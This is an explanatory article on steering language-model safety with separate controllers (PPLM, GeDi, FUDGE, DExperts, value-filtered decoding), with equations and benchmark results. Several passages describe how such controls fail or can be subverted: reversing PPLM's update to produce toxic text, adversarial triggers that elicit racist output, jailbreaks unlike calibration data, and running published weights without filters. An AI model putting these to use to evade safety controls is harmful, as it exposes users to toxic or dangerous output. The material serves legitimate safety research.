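# Controlling a language model's safety behaviour from outside: benefits and costs of separate controllers

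## What it means to control a language model from outside

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers train it on text from across the internet, including insults and dangerous instructions, so they need a way to control what it writes. One way is to train the model further until its behaviour changes. Another is to leave the model, called the core model, as it is and attach a separate component, a controller, that guides, corrects or blocks its output. Researchers first used controllers for fairly modest tasks, such as giving text a cheerful tone. It is much less clear how far developers can rely on them to make a model safe.

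### How a language model writes, and what training changes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and this list of probabilities is the next-token distribution. The software draws one token from the list, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the slightly longer text. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, write this as

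p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Whether a reply is rude or dangerous usually depends on the whole reply, but nothing in the procedure scores it as a whole. This mismatch causes much of the difficulty of control.

A language model is a neural network made of layers of simple units, joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths of these connections, called weights, stay the same from one request to the next. Activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes a text, so they change with every token.

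Training sets a model's weights. In pre-training, developers run the model over billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, selected dataset. Liang and colleagues write the result as Θ + ΔΘ, the old weights plus an update. Alignment training is fine-tuning meant to make the model helpful and safe. In one common form, people judge the model's outputs, and the algorithm shifts the weights towards producing outputs like the ones they preferred. The update is spread across the network and has no labelled part for a trait such as politeness that a developer could later remove.

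Alignment training makes bad outputs less likely, but it does not inspect any particular output, as *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. If a model writes something dangerous once in ten thousand replies, then however good the training is, it provides no way by itself to catch that reply.

### Attributes, and the places where a controller can act

An attribute is a property of text that someone wants to control. Liang and colleagues separate attributes such as safety, sentiment, style and topic from "hard" requirements such as a length limit or a compulsory keyword. A few lines of code can check a length limit without error. Checking for toxicity requires a classifier, a model that estimates the probability that a text is toxic and sometimes makes mistakes.

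A language model that has only been pre-trained has no separate input for attributes such as sentiment or topic. *Attribute Alignment* (Yu, Yu and Sagae, 2021) gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which can continue the words "The issue focused on" but cannot take "positive" or "business" as an extra setting, because its training data had no such labels. Today's chat models accept a request like "be positive" in the prompt, and *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of methods that work without retraining, counts prompting as one of the main families of these methods. But a prompt relies on the core model's trained tendency to follow instructions, so prompting does not move any of the control outside that model.

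A controller can act at three points. It can change the activations inside the network while the core model processes the text, which shifts the next-token distribution. It can change that distribution directly, raising some probabilities and lowering others before the software draws a token. Or it can pass, rewrite or block the finished text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions filters of this last kind, which can screen the user's input as well as the model's output.

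The access a controller needs depends on where it acts. A developer needs the running network to change activations, but only the token probabilities to reweight tokens. A controller that works on finished text needs only black-box access, meaning the ability to send inputs and read outputs, so an outside company can add one to a model without seeing its weights.

Here, an external controller is one that is trained or written separately from the core model and can be removed, regardless of where it operates. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, works deep inside the model but is still external because it leaves the core model's weights unchanged, and deleting it restores the original model exactly.

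### A model of text combined with a judge of the attribute

Much of the work on controllers rests on one piece of probability theory. Write x for a text and a for an attribute. The core model supplies p(x), the probability of writing x. A classifier supplies p(a|x), the probability that x has the attribute. The developer wants p(x|a), the distribution of texts given that they have the attribute. Bayes' rule connects the three:

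p(x|a) = p(x) · p(a|x) / p(a)

The denominator is the same for every text, so it only rescales the result, and the rule shortens to

p(x|a) ∝ p(x) · p(a|x)

Combining a language model with a model that scores text for an attribute produces text with that attribute. The two models can be trained separately. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) adapted this idea from image generation, using a small classifier to guide a language model without changing its weights.

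The plainest way to use the identity is to have the core model write many drafts and keep each draft with probability p(a|x). The surviving drafts follow p(x|a) exactly. The trouble is the waste. If one draft in a thousand has the attribute, each surviving text costs about a thousand drafts. Controllers that act during the writing avoid this by applying the same rule at every token:

p(next token | text so far, a) ∝ p(next token | text so far) · p(a | text so far + next token)

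Suppose the text so far is "The service was" and the attribute is positive sentiment. With invented numbers and only three possible next words, the calculation looks like this:

| Next word | Core model | Controller: chance the finished text is positive | Combined | Combined, controller squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine | 50% | 50% | 54% | 43% |
| terrible | 30% | 10% | 7% | 1% |
| wonderful | 20% | 90% | 39% | 56% |

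The last column shows guidance strength, which sets how strongly a controller influences the output. In *Diffusion Guided Language Modeling*, Lovelace, Kishore and colleagues (2024) write it as an exponent on the controller's term. An exponent of zero leaves the core model unchanged, and one gives Bayes' rule. Higher values strengthen the attribute the controller targets, but produce text that is less likely under the core model.

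The controller's column is the hard one to fill in because its values are forecasts about text that does not exist yet. A review that opens with "terrible" may still end happily. Computing the true value would require checking every possible continuation, so a real controller can only estimate it.

Some kinds of fine-tuning have the same target. Developers often fine-tune with reinforcement learning, which trains the model to increase a numerical reward r(x) while a penalty keeps it close to its original distribution p(x). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that, with the penalty at a standard setting, the optimal distribution is proportional to p(x) · exp(r(x)). If the reward is the logarithm of p(a|x), this becomes p(x) · p(a|x), the identity above. In theory, a fine-tuned model and a controlled one can therefore produce the same text. Fine-tuning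 does the multiplication once and stores the result in the weights, whereas a controller repeats it every time the model runs.

### What fine-tuning achieves on one attribute

Meng, Mehrabi and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute Controlled Fine-tuning for Large Language Models*, compared a separate controller with fine-tuning on toxicity, using nearly the same components for both. They used a toxicity classifier to label text, then trained an eight-layer helper network to estimate, partway through a text, the probability that the finished text would pass. This helper is a controller when it is attached to a frozen model. Their own method multiplies the core model's probabilities by the helper's estimates, fine-tunes the core model towards the product, and repeats the cycle for five rounds.

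Llama-7B, a model with seven billion weights, initially produced toxic text in 23.0% of its completions. The controller reduced this to 14.4%, ordinary reinforcement learning to 12.3%, and the paper's fine-tuning to about 11%. Another experiment mixed in general text and measured how much each method lowered scores on unrelated tests, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects.

| Llama-7B | Toxic outputs | MMLU | Commonsense reasoning |
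|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 23.0% | 35.1 | 75.6 |
| Fine-tuned on data with toxic text removed | 21.9% | 34.6 | 75.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 15.2% | 33.6 | 73.2 |
| Controller on the frozen model | 16.8% | 31.1 | 71.4 |
| Fine-tuning by Meng and colleagues | 14.2% | 33.9 | 73.6 |

The controller removed less toxicity and did more damage. On a second model, Falcon-7B, the two approaches tied at 7.3% toxic outputs, but the controller again did more damage on both tests. The evidence is limited. The models are small and old, and they generated only 32 tokens at a time. The inventors of the winning method ran the comparison, and they used the same classifier to guide the training and grade the results. Even so, fine-tuning looks like the better tool for controlling a single attribute that everyone agrees on in advance, so the case for a separate controller has to rest on other benefits.

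### The count, and the argument for separation

The cost of fine-tuning comes mostly from having many attributes to control. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) names costly retraining for each new attribute, or set of attributes, as a major drawback, along with the risk to the model's general fluency. As an example of a side effect, Yu and colleagues note that a model fine-tuned on product reviews to make it positive or negative tends to write product reviews whatever the prompt.

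Lovelace and colleagues add that every combination of attributes, such as humorous but not toxic, needs its own model, which someone must fine-tune and host. If a customer can switch five attributes on or off (polite, formal, humorous, non-toxic, and refusing dangerous requests), there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations, which require up to 32 fine-tuned models, or 31 if "all off" is simply the original. With controllers, the developer trains five components and switches on the ones each customer wants. Ten attributes would require up to 1,024 fine-tuned models but only ten controllers. Lovelace and colleagues describe this by saying that their method "decouples model training from attribute control".

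Thirty-two is an upper limit, though, and the count is weaker evidence than it seems, because fine-tuning need not produce a full copy of the model each time. *Output Composability of QLoRA PEFT Modules for Plug-and-Play Attribute-Controlled Text Generation* (2026) reports that small modules, each fine-tuned separately on top of the same model, still work when a developer adds their outputs together. The experiments covered two to five modules, for sentiment and topic only. Such modules can be removed, so they are already controllers in the sense used here.

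The count is also weakest for safety. A company that runs a public chatbot will want refusal of dangerous requests switched on for nearly everyone, and an attribute that is always on doubles nothing. What speaks for moving safety into a controller is the pace of revision. Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026), in *Swiss-Knife*, make this case: safety requirements and regulations keep shifting, and a developer who stores them in the weights must run a new round of fine-tuning for each change. In their system, exchanging one scoring component for another takes 0.05 milliseconds. (Training the new component takes longer, of course.)

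Set out in full, the argument for separation needs four premises:

1. A small controller can recognise the attribute.
2. Its judgement holds on the text towards which it pushes the core model.
3. Controllers combine without interfering with one another.
4. The controller stays in the path between the core model and the reader.

If all four hold, a developer can add, revise or drop an attribute by training one small component, and can move parts of safety alignment out of the core model.

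Some attributes seem easy for a classifier to recognise. Lovelace and colleagues control sentiment and toxicity with one logistic regression per attribute, which is about the simplest classifier possible. But sentiment shows in the choice of words, whereas judging whether a chemistry answer would help someone make a weapon requires knowledge of chemistry. A classifier small enough to need little compute may not encode enough of that knowledge.

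A controller must also recognise an attribute in text that its own steering has changed. It pushes the core model towards whatever scores highly, including text that scores highly by mistake. Dathathri and colleagues warn that unchecked steering quickly produces "unrealistic adversarial or fooling examples". High accuracy on text written by people is therefore weak evidence of accuracy under steering, and weaker still when a user is deliberately searching for the classifier's mistakes. Fine-tuning does not avoid this problem. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that if their toxicity classifier relies on a superficial shortcut, the fine-tuned model may learn the same shortcut.

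Combining controllers' forecasts can give a wrong answer even when each forecast is right. For example, a half-written reply might have a 50% chance of ending as a refusal and a 50% chance of ending as a joke, but no chance of being both. If one controller forecasts refusals and another forecasts jokes, multiplying their forecasts gives a 25% chance of a humorous refusal, when the true chance is zero.

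Karmakar and colleagues found a cruder form of interference, in which one scorer can outweigh another because its scores vary more. Their system proposes seven candidate continuations at each step and ranks them with three equally weighted scorers, for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The harmlessness scores varied about six times as widely as the honesty scores, so without rescaling, harmlessness would have had about 52% of the influence and honesty 9%. When the researchers switched off rescaling throughout the system, honesty as rated by another language model fell from 0.66 to 0.41, while safety did not measurably change. Even with rescaling, the weights they set had only a weak and statistically insignificant relation to the results. The three scorers also slowed the system from 24.5 tokens per second to 2.1.

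The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines models with an interface, content processing and other components. A filter is part of the system. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can send every reply through the filter, but if it publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter. The effects of alignment training are in the weights and remain when the weights are copied, although anyone who has the weights can fine-tune them again.

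## PPLM: a small classifier guides a frozen model

In December 2019, researchers at Uber AI, Caltech and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology applied the identity p(x|a) ∝ p(x) · p(a|x) directly to text. Their Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM) keeps a 345-million-weight version of GPT-2 frozen and attaches a controller that has either roughly a thousand weights per attribute or no weights.

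PPLM uses two kinds of controller. One is a bag of words, a list that someone writes by hand, and has no weights. The list for science includes "atom", "experiment" and "laboratory". The other is a single-layer classifier, which Dathathri and colleagues trained on film reviews labelled for sentiment and comments labelled for toxicity.

A thousand weights are enough to judge the tone of a sentence because the classifier works on GPT-2's final activations, averaged over the text, so the core model has already done most of the interpretation. But the controller can use only distinctions that those activations contain. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind found a small example of this in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). When they removed toxic documents from the core model's training data, PPLM's toxicity classifier got slightly worse at recognising toxicity. Its F1 score,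 which counts both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.78 to 0.73.

### One step of generation

PPLM steers the core model by changing its stored record of the text so far. Each layer of GPT-2 stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token. To compute the next token, the network compares the current position with the keys to determine how much each earlier token counts, then mixes the values in those proportions. Dathathri and colleagues call the whole store the history, H. Earlier text affects later predictions only through H, so changing H is enough to steer them.

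Producing one token goes like this:

1. The core model runs as usual and produces its next-token distribution.
2. The controller computes a score, log p(a|x), the logarithm of the estimated probability that the text has the attribute.
3. The software works backwards through the network to find the gradient, which gives, for each number in H, how the score would change if that number rose slightly.
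4. It moves H a small step in the direction that raises the score, then repeats the scoring and the step, three times in all for a word list and ten for a classifier.
5. The core model runs again with the altered history, and the software draws the next token from the new distribution.

The whole cycle starts again for the next token, which makes PPLM slow. (Later activation methods usually work out the push once, in advance.)

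Written as a formula, with ΔH for the accumulated change to the history, starting at zero, each update is

ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ, where g = ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH)

Here g is the gradient and ‖g‖ its length. The step size α sets the guidance strength. Dividing by the gradient's length prevents a large gradient from causing a very large step. With γ = 1, the setting for sentiment, each step has length α in every layer.

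For a bag of words w₁ to wₖ, the score is simply the logarithm of their combined probability of coming next:

log p(a|x) = log( p(w₁) + p(w₂) + … + p(wₖ) )

Suppose the science words together have a probability of 0.05. The score is log 0.05, or about −3.00. If the updates raise their probability to 0.20, the score rises to −1.61, and the probability of all other words falls from 0.95 to 0.80. Because the score is a logarithm, it rises by the same amount whenever the probability doubles, whether from 1% to 2% or from 20% to 40%.

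Related words outside the list also tend to become more likely, because the change affects the model's representation of the text. In one science sample, GPT-2 wrote "question" and "philosophers" before "laws", its first word from the list. Multiplying the probabilities of the listed words would not have made related words more likely.

Using a classifier requires an extra step because it scores text that includes the next token, which PPLM has not yet sampled, and a gradient cannot pass through random sampling. PPLM therefore feeds the network a blend of all the candidate tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Because this looks only one token ahead, the score only roughly approximates the chance that the finished text will have the attribute.

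### Text that scores well and reads badly

This update does not reward good English. A developer who asks for text about science wants a few science words in the passage, but the bag-of-words score is highest when every token comes from the word list.

Dathathri and colleagues varied the strength of the push, α, using the opening "The potato". With α at 0.01, the value in most of their topic tests, GPT-2 wrote a plausible-looking paragraph about research on the potato's health risks. At 0.05 it wrote one sentence about a laboratory experiment and then repeated "experiment" until the end, text that still scores highly on the controller's measure of science writing. There is also no fixed safe limit, since one passage at 0.03 was fluent while another at the same setting collapsed into "science science science".

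One of PPLM's two main restraints is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the steered and original next-token distributions. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The penalty has a weight of 0.01. In the example above, if the probabilities of all the science words rise by one factor and those of all other words fall by another, the divergence is roughly 0.1. The weighted penalty is then about 0.001, compared with a gain of 1.39 in the score.

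The other restraint, called fusion, mixes the steered distribution p̃ with the original p just before the software draws a token:

final probability ∝ p̃^γ₂ · p^(1−γ₂)

The mixing weight γ₂ is usually between 0.8 and 0.95. At 0.9, the science words in the example drop from 20% to about 18%. Fusion has a larger effect on a word that makes no sense in context. If the original model gives such a word a one-in-a-million chance and the steered model gives it 20%, fusion lowers it to about 7%, which is still high. On these numbers, both restraints are mild, and PPLM depends heavily on taking only a few small steps. Stopping the updates after 20 tokens also prevented some collapses.

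The controller's own score is therefore poor evidence that steering has worked. *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models* (Madotto, Ishii and colleagues, 2020) attached PPLM to DialoGPT, a chat model trained on Reddit conversations. The steering classifiers classified 73.3% of the replies as having the intended attribute, while separate classifiers trained on different data classified only 49.5% that way. Some of that gap may reflect different standards, since the separate sentiment classifier was trained on product reviews. Human judges found no significant loss of naturalness at the chosen settings. However, fluency broke down once the step size and number of updates passed a threshold, and the usable range was narrower for negative replies than for positive ones.

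Newer models and classifiers have the same problem, which also appears when toxicity is suppressed without an external controller. In *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, Beniwal and Singh (2026) edited the weights of Llama-3.2-3B to suppress toxicity. A moderate edit lowered the share of outputs that one safety classifier flagged from 37.8% to 32.2%. After a much stronger edit, two safety classifiers flagged 0% of outputs because the model no longer produced coherent text. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 22 to 9,297.

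### Results on topic and sentiment

Dathathri and colleagues tested seven topics and two sentiments, starting from neutral openings such as "In summary" and "The lake". They used the controller to steer the writing through updates to H, to rank up to ten finished drafts after the software had discarded the most repetitive ones, or to do both. Human annotators judged whether each text had the intended topic or sentiment and rated its fluency from 1 to 5.

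| Method | On topic | Fluency, topic | Right sentiment | Fluency, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Ranking only | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Updates only | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Updates and ranking | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

For topics, nearly all of the control came from the updates. Ten ordinary drafts that begin "In summary" will rarely include one about the military, so ranking them helps little. Ranking is more useful for sentiment, because annotators already counted about a third of GPT-2's unsteered texts as negative. There, ranking alone did slightly better than updates alone, without the loss of fluency. Adding ranking to the updates recovered some of the lost fluency, probably because it removed the repetitive drafts.

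The share of text on target varied widely by topic, from 27% for the military to 69% for politics. The improvement in sentiment control was also smaller when measured by a separate sentiment classifier (from 52.2% to 78.8%) than when rated by human judges.

PPLM did slightly better than CTRL on topics (56% to 50%) and slightly worse on sentiment (70% to 77%). CTRL has 1.6 billion weights and was trained with about 50 control codes, so this is a good result for such a small addition. PPLM also beat a version of GPT-2 that other researchers had fine-tuned for positive text, scoring 84.4% against either 13.3% or 26.7%, depending on the table in the paper. This is weak evidence against fine-tuning in general, because the PPLM team used an existing model instead of training one for the test.

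PPLM can also run several controllers at once. The paper provides sample texts for mixtures of three or four controllers, but no scores. One sample, with controllers for winter, politics, kitchens and positive sentiment, opens with Vladimir Putin signing a law about state oil companies and then moves directly to praise of frozen food.

### The detoxification test

To reduce toxicity, PPLM moves H in the direction that lowers a toxicity classifier's score. Dathathri and colleagues tested this on thirteen openings. Ten were adversarial triggers, strings of near-gibberish that an algorithm had optimised to make GPT-2 produce racist text, and three were single ordinary words. The researchers generated 50 passages per opening with and without PPLM, and four volunteers labelled them.

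| Opening | Toxic, unchanged GPT-2 | Toxic, with PPLM |
|---|---|---|
| Ten adversarial triggers | 318 of 500 (63.6%) | 23 of 500 (4.6%) |
| "Asians" | 5 of 50 (10%) | 3 of 50 (6%) |
| "Jews" | 6 of 50 (12%) | 2 of 50 (4%) |
| "Blacks" | 4 of 50 (8%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |

The paper describes PPLM as working well on both the triggers and the ordinary words. For the triggers, the drop in toxicity is far too large to be chance. For the ordinary words, toxicity rose in one case out of three, and none of the changes is statistically significant. Across the three words, the number of toxic passages fell from 15 to 10 out of 150. Fifty passages per word are too few to detect a fall from 8% to 4%, so the test doesn't show whether PPLM reduces toxicity for ordinary words.

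Even the result on the triggers is less reassuring than it looks. The algorithm had searched for strings that worked on the unmodified GPT-2, so almost any change to the activations might weaken them, and the paper does not compare PPLM with a random change of the same size. It also reports no triggers optimised against GPT-2 with PPLM attached, which a determined attacker would look for. *Leashing the Inner Demons* (2022) later used the same openings to test a method with no separate toxicity classifier. That method did about as well as PPLM on the triggers and produced 1, 2 and 3 toxic passages out of 50 on the three ordinary words.

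Results for ordinary text are clearer in larger tests. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) introduced a set of 100,000 openings for measuring toxicity, and Welbl and colleagues used it to compare PPLM with other methods. The table shows the chance that Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, rates at least one of 25 continuations as toxic.

| Model | Toxic openings | Non-toxic openings | No opening |
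|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 88% | 48% | 33% |
| GPT-2 with PPLM | 49% | 17% | 5% |
| DeepMind's model | 87% | 44% | 16% |
| DeepMind's model with PPLM | 76% | 25% | 5% |
| DeepMind's model with an output filter | 31% | 5% | 1% |

PPLM reduces toxicity on ordinary openings by a useful amount. But on DeepMind's 1.4-billion-weight model, it barely helped when the opening was already toxic. Someone who tried each toxic opening 25 times would still have got toxic text at least once from about three in four of them.

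The output filter did better in every column, and it is much simpler. The core model writes up to four drafts, and the filter returns the first one that a toxicity classifier rates as almost certainly harmless, or the least toxic if none qualifies. However, the filter's classifier was a full neural network, while PPLM's was a single layer, so the comparison does not show whether the better results came from filtering instead of steering or from using a stronger classifier.

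Welbl and colleagues also had people rate the texts, and these ratings confirmed that the detoxification methods reduced toxicity. After strong detoxification, however, most of the texts that Perspective API still scored as highly toxic were false alarms, and mentions of identity groups were disproportionately common among them. Lowering the automatic score further could therefore suppress harmless text about those groups without making the output any less toxic.

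Using PPLM to steer a model away from insults against Muslims or gay people also makes it worse at modelling ordinary sentences about them. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), detoxifying with PPLM multiplied the model's perplexity by 2.1 on non-toxic tweets in White-aligned English, and by 4.3 on tweets that mention minority identities.

These tests covered only offensive language, so they do not show whether such a small controller could recognise dangerous instructions.

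### Running the controller in reverse

Changing one sign in PPLM's update makes it add toxicity instead of removing it. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that "nearly the same mechanism could be exploited to instead create more toxic language". They argue that any general-purpose technology carries such possibilities, and that on balance their work creates more value than risk. They did not measure how well the reversed controller works, but their sentiment results suggest that it would work about as well, since PPLM reached 74.8% for positive text and 72.6% for negative.

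Reversing PPLM requires access to the core model's activations and gradients, so users with only black-box access cannot do it. Anyone can do it with GPT-2, because its weights are public. Keeping the toxicity classifier secret would make little difference, because anyone with the weights could train another single-layer classifier on public comments.

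## Controllers that reweight the next word

PPLM needs the core model's activations and gradients, and it runs the model many times for every token. In 2020 and 2021, three research groups built controllers that multiply each next-token probability by a score for that token, without intervening inside the model.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get into a neighbour's locked house, and the attribute is that the reply should be safe. With invented numbers and only three possible first words, one step looks like this:

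| First word | Core model | Controller: chance the reply ends up safe | Product | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Sorry | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Why | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

The products add up to 0.48, and dividing each by that sum turns them back into probabilities. "Sure" drops from the most likely word to the least likely. If the scores are right, the sum also means that the uncontrolled model would give a safe reply 48% of the time.

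The three groups obtained the controller's scores in different ways.

### GeDi, FUDGE and DExperts

An ordinary classifier would have to run once for every candidate token, and a vocabulary contains tens of thousands of them. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, avoided this by using a small language model as the classifier. They fine-tuned a 345-million-weight GPT-2 on texts with a label at the front, so that it learned to write toxic text after one label and non-toxic text after the other. During generation the small model runs twice, once with each label, and each run gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. If both labels are equally common, Bayes' rule turns the two results into a score:

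P(safe | text) = P(text | safe) / [ P(text | safe) + P(text | unsafe) ]

Here "text" means everything written so far plus the candidate token. If "Sorry" has a probability of 0.45 after the safe label and 0.05 after the unsafe one, its score is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. Krause and colleagues raise the score to the power of ω, the guidance strength, which is greater than 1.

Comparing the two labels also cancels out whatever they have in common. Krause and colleagues trained their sentiment controller on film reviews. When it wrote positive continuations of book chapters by itself, human raters judged more than half of them to resemble film reviews. When the same small model guided a 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2, the share was 2%, and the tone was more positive. A word like "cinematic" is about as likely in a good review as in a bad one, so its score stays near 0.5 and the controller does not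 favour it.

Raters scored the toxicity of 100 samples per model from 1 (non-toxic) to 3 (toxic). GeDi lowered the average from 1.45 to between 1.13 and 1.17 without reducing writing quality. It also ran more than thirty times faster than PPLM.

In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) trained a classifier to predict a finished text's label from its beginning. They took labelled texts, cut each one off after every token, and gave each fragment the full text's label. A formal letter of 100 tokens becomes 100 training examples, all labelled formal, even though the shortest may contain only the word "I". From these fragments the classifier learns how often a given beginning leads to a formal text. During generation, the classifier scores the core model's 200 most likely tokens, and the software multiplies its probabilities by the core model's, as in the table above.

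A controller trained this way can steer the text towards something several words ahead. One sample, steered towards a list of words about space, mentions a "mysterious ship". "Ship" is not on the list, but it leads easily to "Earth", which is. Yang and Klein also had GPT-2 complete couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets. The new line had to be in iambic pentameter, rhyme with the line before, and end a sentence. They trained a separate classifier for each requirement and added the logarithms of the scores.

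With FUDGE, 44% of the lines met all three requirements, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned GPT-2 and none for PPLM. Shakespeare's own lines passed the automatic check only 45% of the time, so the check is narrow. Yang and Klein suspect that PPLM failed because its classifiers read GPT-2's final activations, where information about metre and rhyme is hard to extract. FUDGE's classifiers read the text itself. FUDGE's lines were less grammatical than those of the unchanged GPT-2. Adding the classifiers' scores is also correct only if the attributes are independent, as metre and rhyme roughly are.

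Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used two small language models. They fine-tuned an "expert" on non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" on toxic ones. The method works on logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. If z is the core model's logit for a token, the new logit is

z + α(z_expert − z_antiexpert)

Adding to a logit multiplies the probability, so this formula multiplies the core model's probability by (P_expert / P_antiexpert)^α. If the expert gives a word twice the probability that the anti-expert does, then α = 2, the paper's setting for toxicity, makes the word four times as likely before rescaling. Unlike a GeDi score, which cannot exceed 1, this ratio has no upper limit, so a strange word that the anti-expert almost never uses could get a very large boost. Liu and colleagues therefore discard tokens to which the core model assigns low probability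 before applying the formula.

The comparison used harmless openings, with 25 continuations of each. The table reports the perplexity of the resulting text under a larger GPT-2, where lower means more fluent.

| Controller on GPT-2 | At least one toxic continuation in 25 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 25 |
| PPLM | 51.8% | 33 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60 |
| DExperts | 12.8% | 32 |

PPLM's result conflicts with the earlier test in *RealToxicityPrompts*, where PPLM lowered the same measure from 48% to 17% on non-toxic openings. Liu and colleagues retrained PPLM's classifier for a larger GPT-2, and its settings may not have suited the larger model.

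The benefit of DExperts was smaller in human ratings than in automatic scores. When raters compared pairs of texts, they judged its output less toxic than GPT-2's only 10 percentage points more often than they judged it more toxic. The difference was small partly because most single continuations of a harmless opening are not toxic even without DExperts.

DExperts provides some evidence that training a controller can take little data and time. About 650 toxic comments and three minutes of fine-tuning were enough to match GeDi's reduction in toxicity. However, control was much weaker when the opening favoured the opposite sentiment. DExperts produced positive text 94% of the time from neutral openings, but only 36% from openings that GPT-2 always continued negatively.

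### Judging a reply before it is finished

Safety often depends on words that the core model has not written yet. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov et al., 2026) gives an example in which a user asks Mistral-7B how to open all the fire hydrants in town. Two versions of the reply begin identically, explaining that in most places it is illegal to tamper with hydrants "without". One continues with "permission" and then gives a step-by-step guide, while the other continues with "authorization" and then advises against trying. Nothing in the shared beginning is dangerous, so a classifier that judges only the words written so far cannot tell the two apart at that point.

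A value function estimates where the text is heading. For a reply that is partly written,

V(text so far) = the probability that the finished reply is safe, if the core model writes the rest

A developer could measure V directly by having the core model finish the reply 100 times and counting the safe endings. If 80 are safe, V is about 0.8. Doing that for every candidate token would be far too slow, so developers train a small network to predict V.

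*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) describes two ways to train the network. The first is FUDGE's method of labelling fragments by their outcome, which requires training texts written by the core model. The second can use texts from any source. It relies on the fact that the value before the next token must equal the average value after it, weighted by the core model's probabilities. Training adjusts the network's estimates until they satisfy this equality. In the example of the locked house, the value before the first word is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.48.

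Both ways tie the value function to one core model. One advantage of FUDGE, according to Yang and Klein, is that a developer can swap in another core model that uses the same tokens. The classifier would still run, but it would predict how the model that wrote its training data tends to continue a text. One model may usually follow "Sure" with instructions, and another with a polite warning. A developer who replaces the core model would probably have to retrain the controller too, which makes the controller less separate from the core model than it looks.

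### Intervening only when the forecast is bad

Most replies from a modern chat model are already safe, but a controller that reweights every token can change those too. Einbinder and colleagues call such a change an unnecessary intervention. It doesn't make the reply safer and may make it less helpful or less coherent.

In theory, Bayes' rule avoids this problem. With a perfect value function and a guidance strength of one, it would remove the unsafe replies and keep all the safe ones in their original proportions. But real value functions have errors, and developers often magnify those errors by increasing the guidance strength.

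Value-filtered decoding replaces the multiplication with a cut-off. The core model may use only tokens whose value is at least c. With c = 0.5 in the example above, the filter removes "Sure" and leaves "Sorry" and "Why" in their original ratio of three to two, so their probabilities become 60% and 40%. With c = 0.05, nothing changes.

The software draws one token from the core model and keeps it if its value is high enough. If not, it draws up to 39 more and takes the first that passes. If none passes, it uses the one with the highest value. A three-layer probe assigns the values, and it has roughly 34 million weights when attached to a model with seven billion. Einbinder and colleagues trained the probe on 5,000 prompts, with 16 or 24 replies to each.

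They prove a limit on unnecessary interventions. If the core model answers a prompt safely with probability p, and the value function is exact, then

chance of disturbing a safe reply ≤ c/(1 − c) · (1 − p)/p

For p = 0.9 and c = 0.3, the limit is 4.8%. The proof uses the odds of a bad ending, (1 − V)/V, as the reply grows. Among replies that turn out safe, these odds stay the same on average from one token to the next. Any non-negative quantity with this property has at most a 1 in k chance of ever growing k-fold. Here the odds start at 1/9 and must exceed 7/3 to trigger the filter, a 21-fold rise, so the chance that a safe reply triggers it is at most 1/21.

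A trained probe is not exact, so the proof does not cover it. Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold c by experiment instead. They take about 1,000 replies that the probe has not seen, keep the safe ones, and record the lowest value that each reached. They then choose the highest c at which at most a chosen share α of the safe replies would have triggered the filter. This limit on false alarms holds however poor the probe is, because a poor probe leads to a lower threshold.

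The method assumes that new requests resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and someone designing a jailbreak will try to make sure they don't. It also limits only false alarms, not the number of harmful replies that get through.

### What the filter achieved

The experiments used three core models, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, with prompts from three public safety datasets (HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF). None of them tested jailbreaks. Einbinder and colleagues compared their filter with three earlier methods that steer by a score during generation, and gave all of them the same probe. The earlier methods changed every reply, including every one that was already safe. The new filter left many replies exactly as they were:

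| Permitted rate of unnecessary intervention, α | HH-RLHF: unchanged | HH-RLHF: safe | BeaverTails: unchanged | BeaverTails: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controller | 100% | 84% | 100% | 86% |
| 5% | 83% | 83% | 85% | 87% |
| 25% | 64% | 90% | 69% | 86% |
| 45% | 44% | 94% | 48% | 90% |
| 65% | 31% | 96% | 31% | 93% |
| 85% | 13% | 96% | 15% | 95% |

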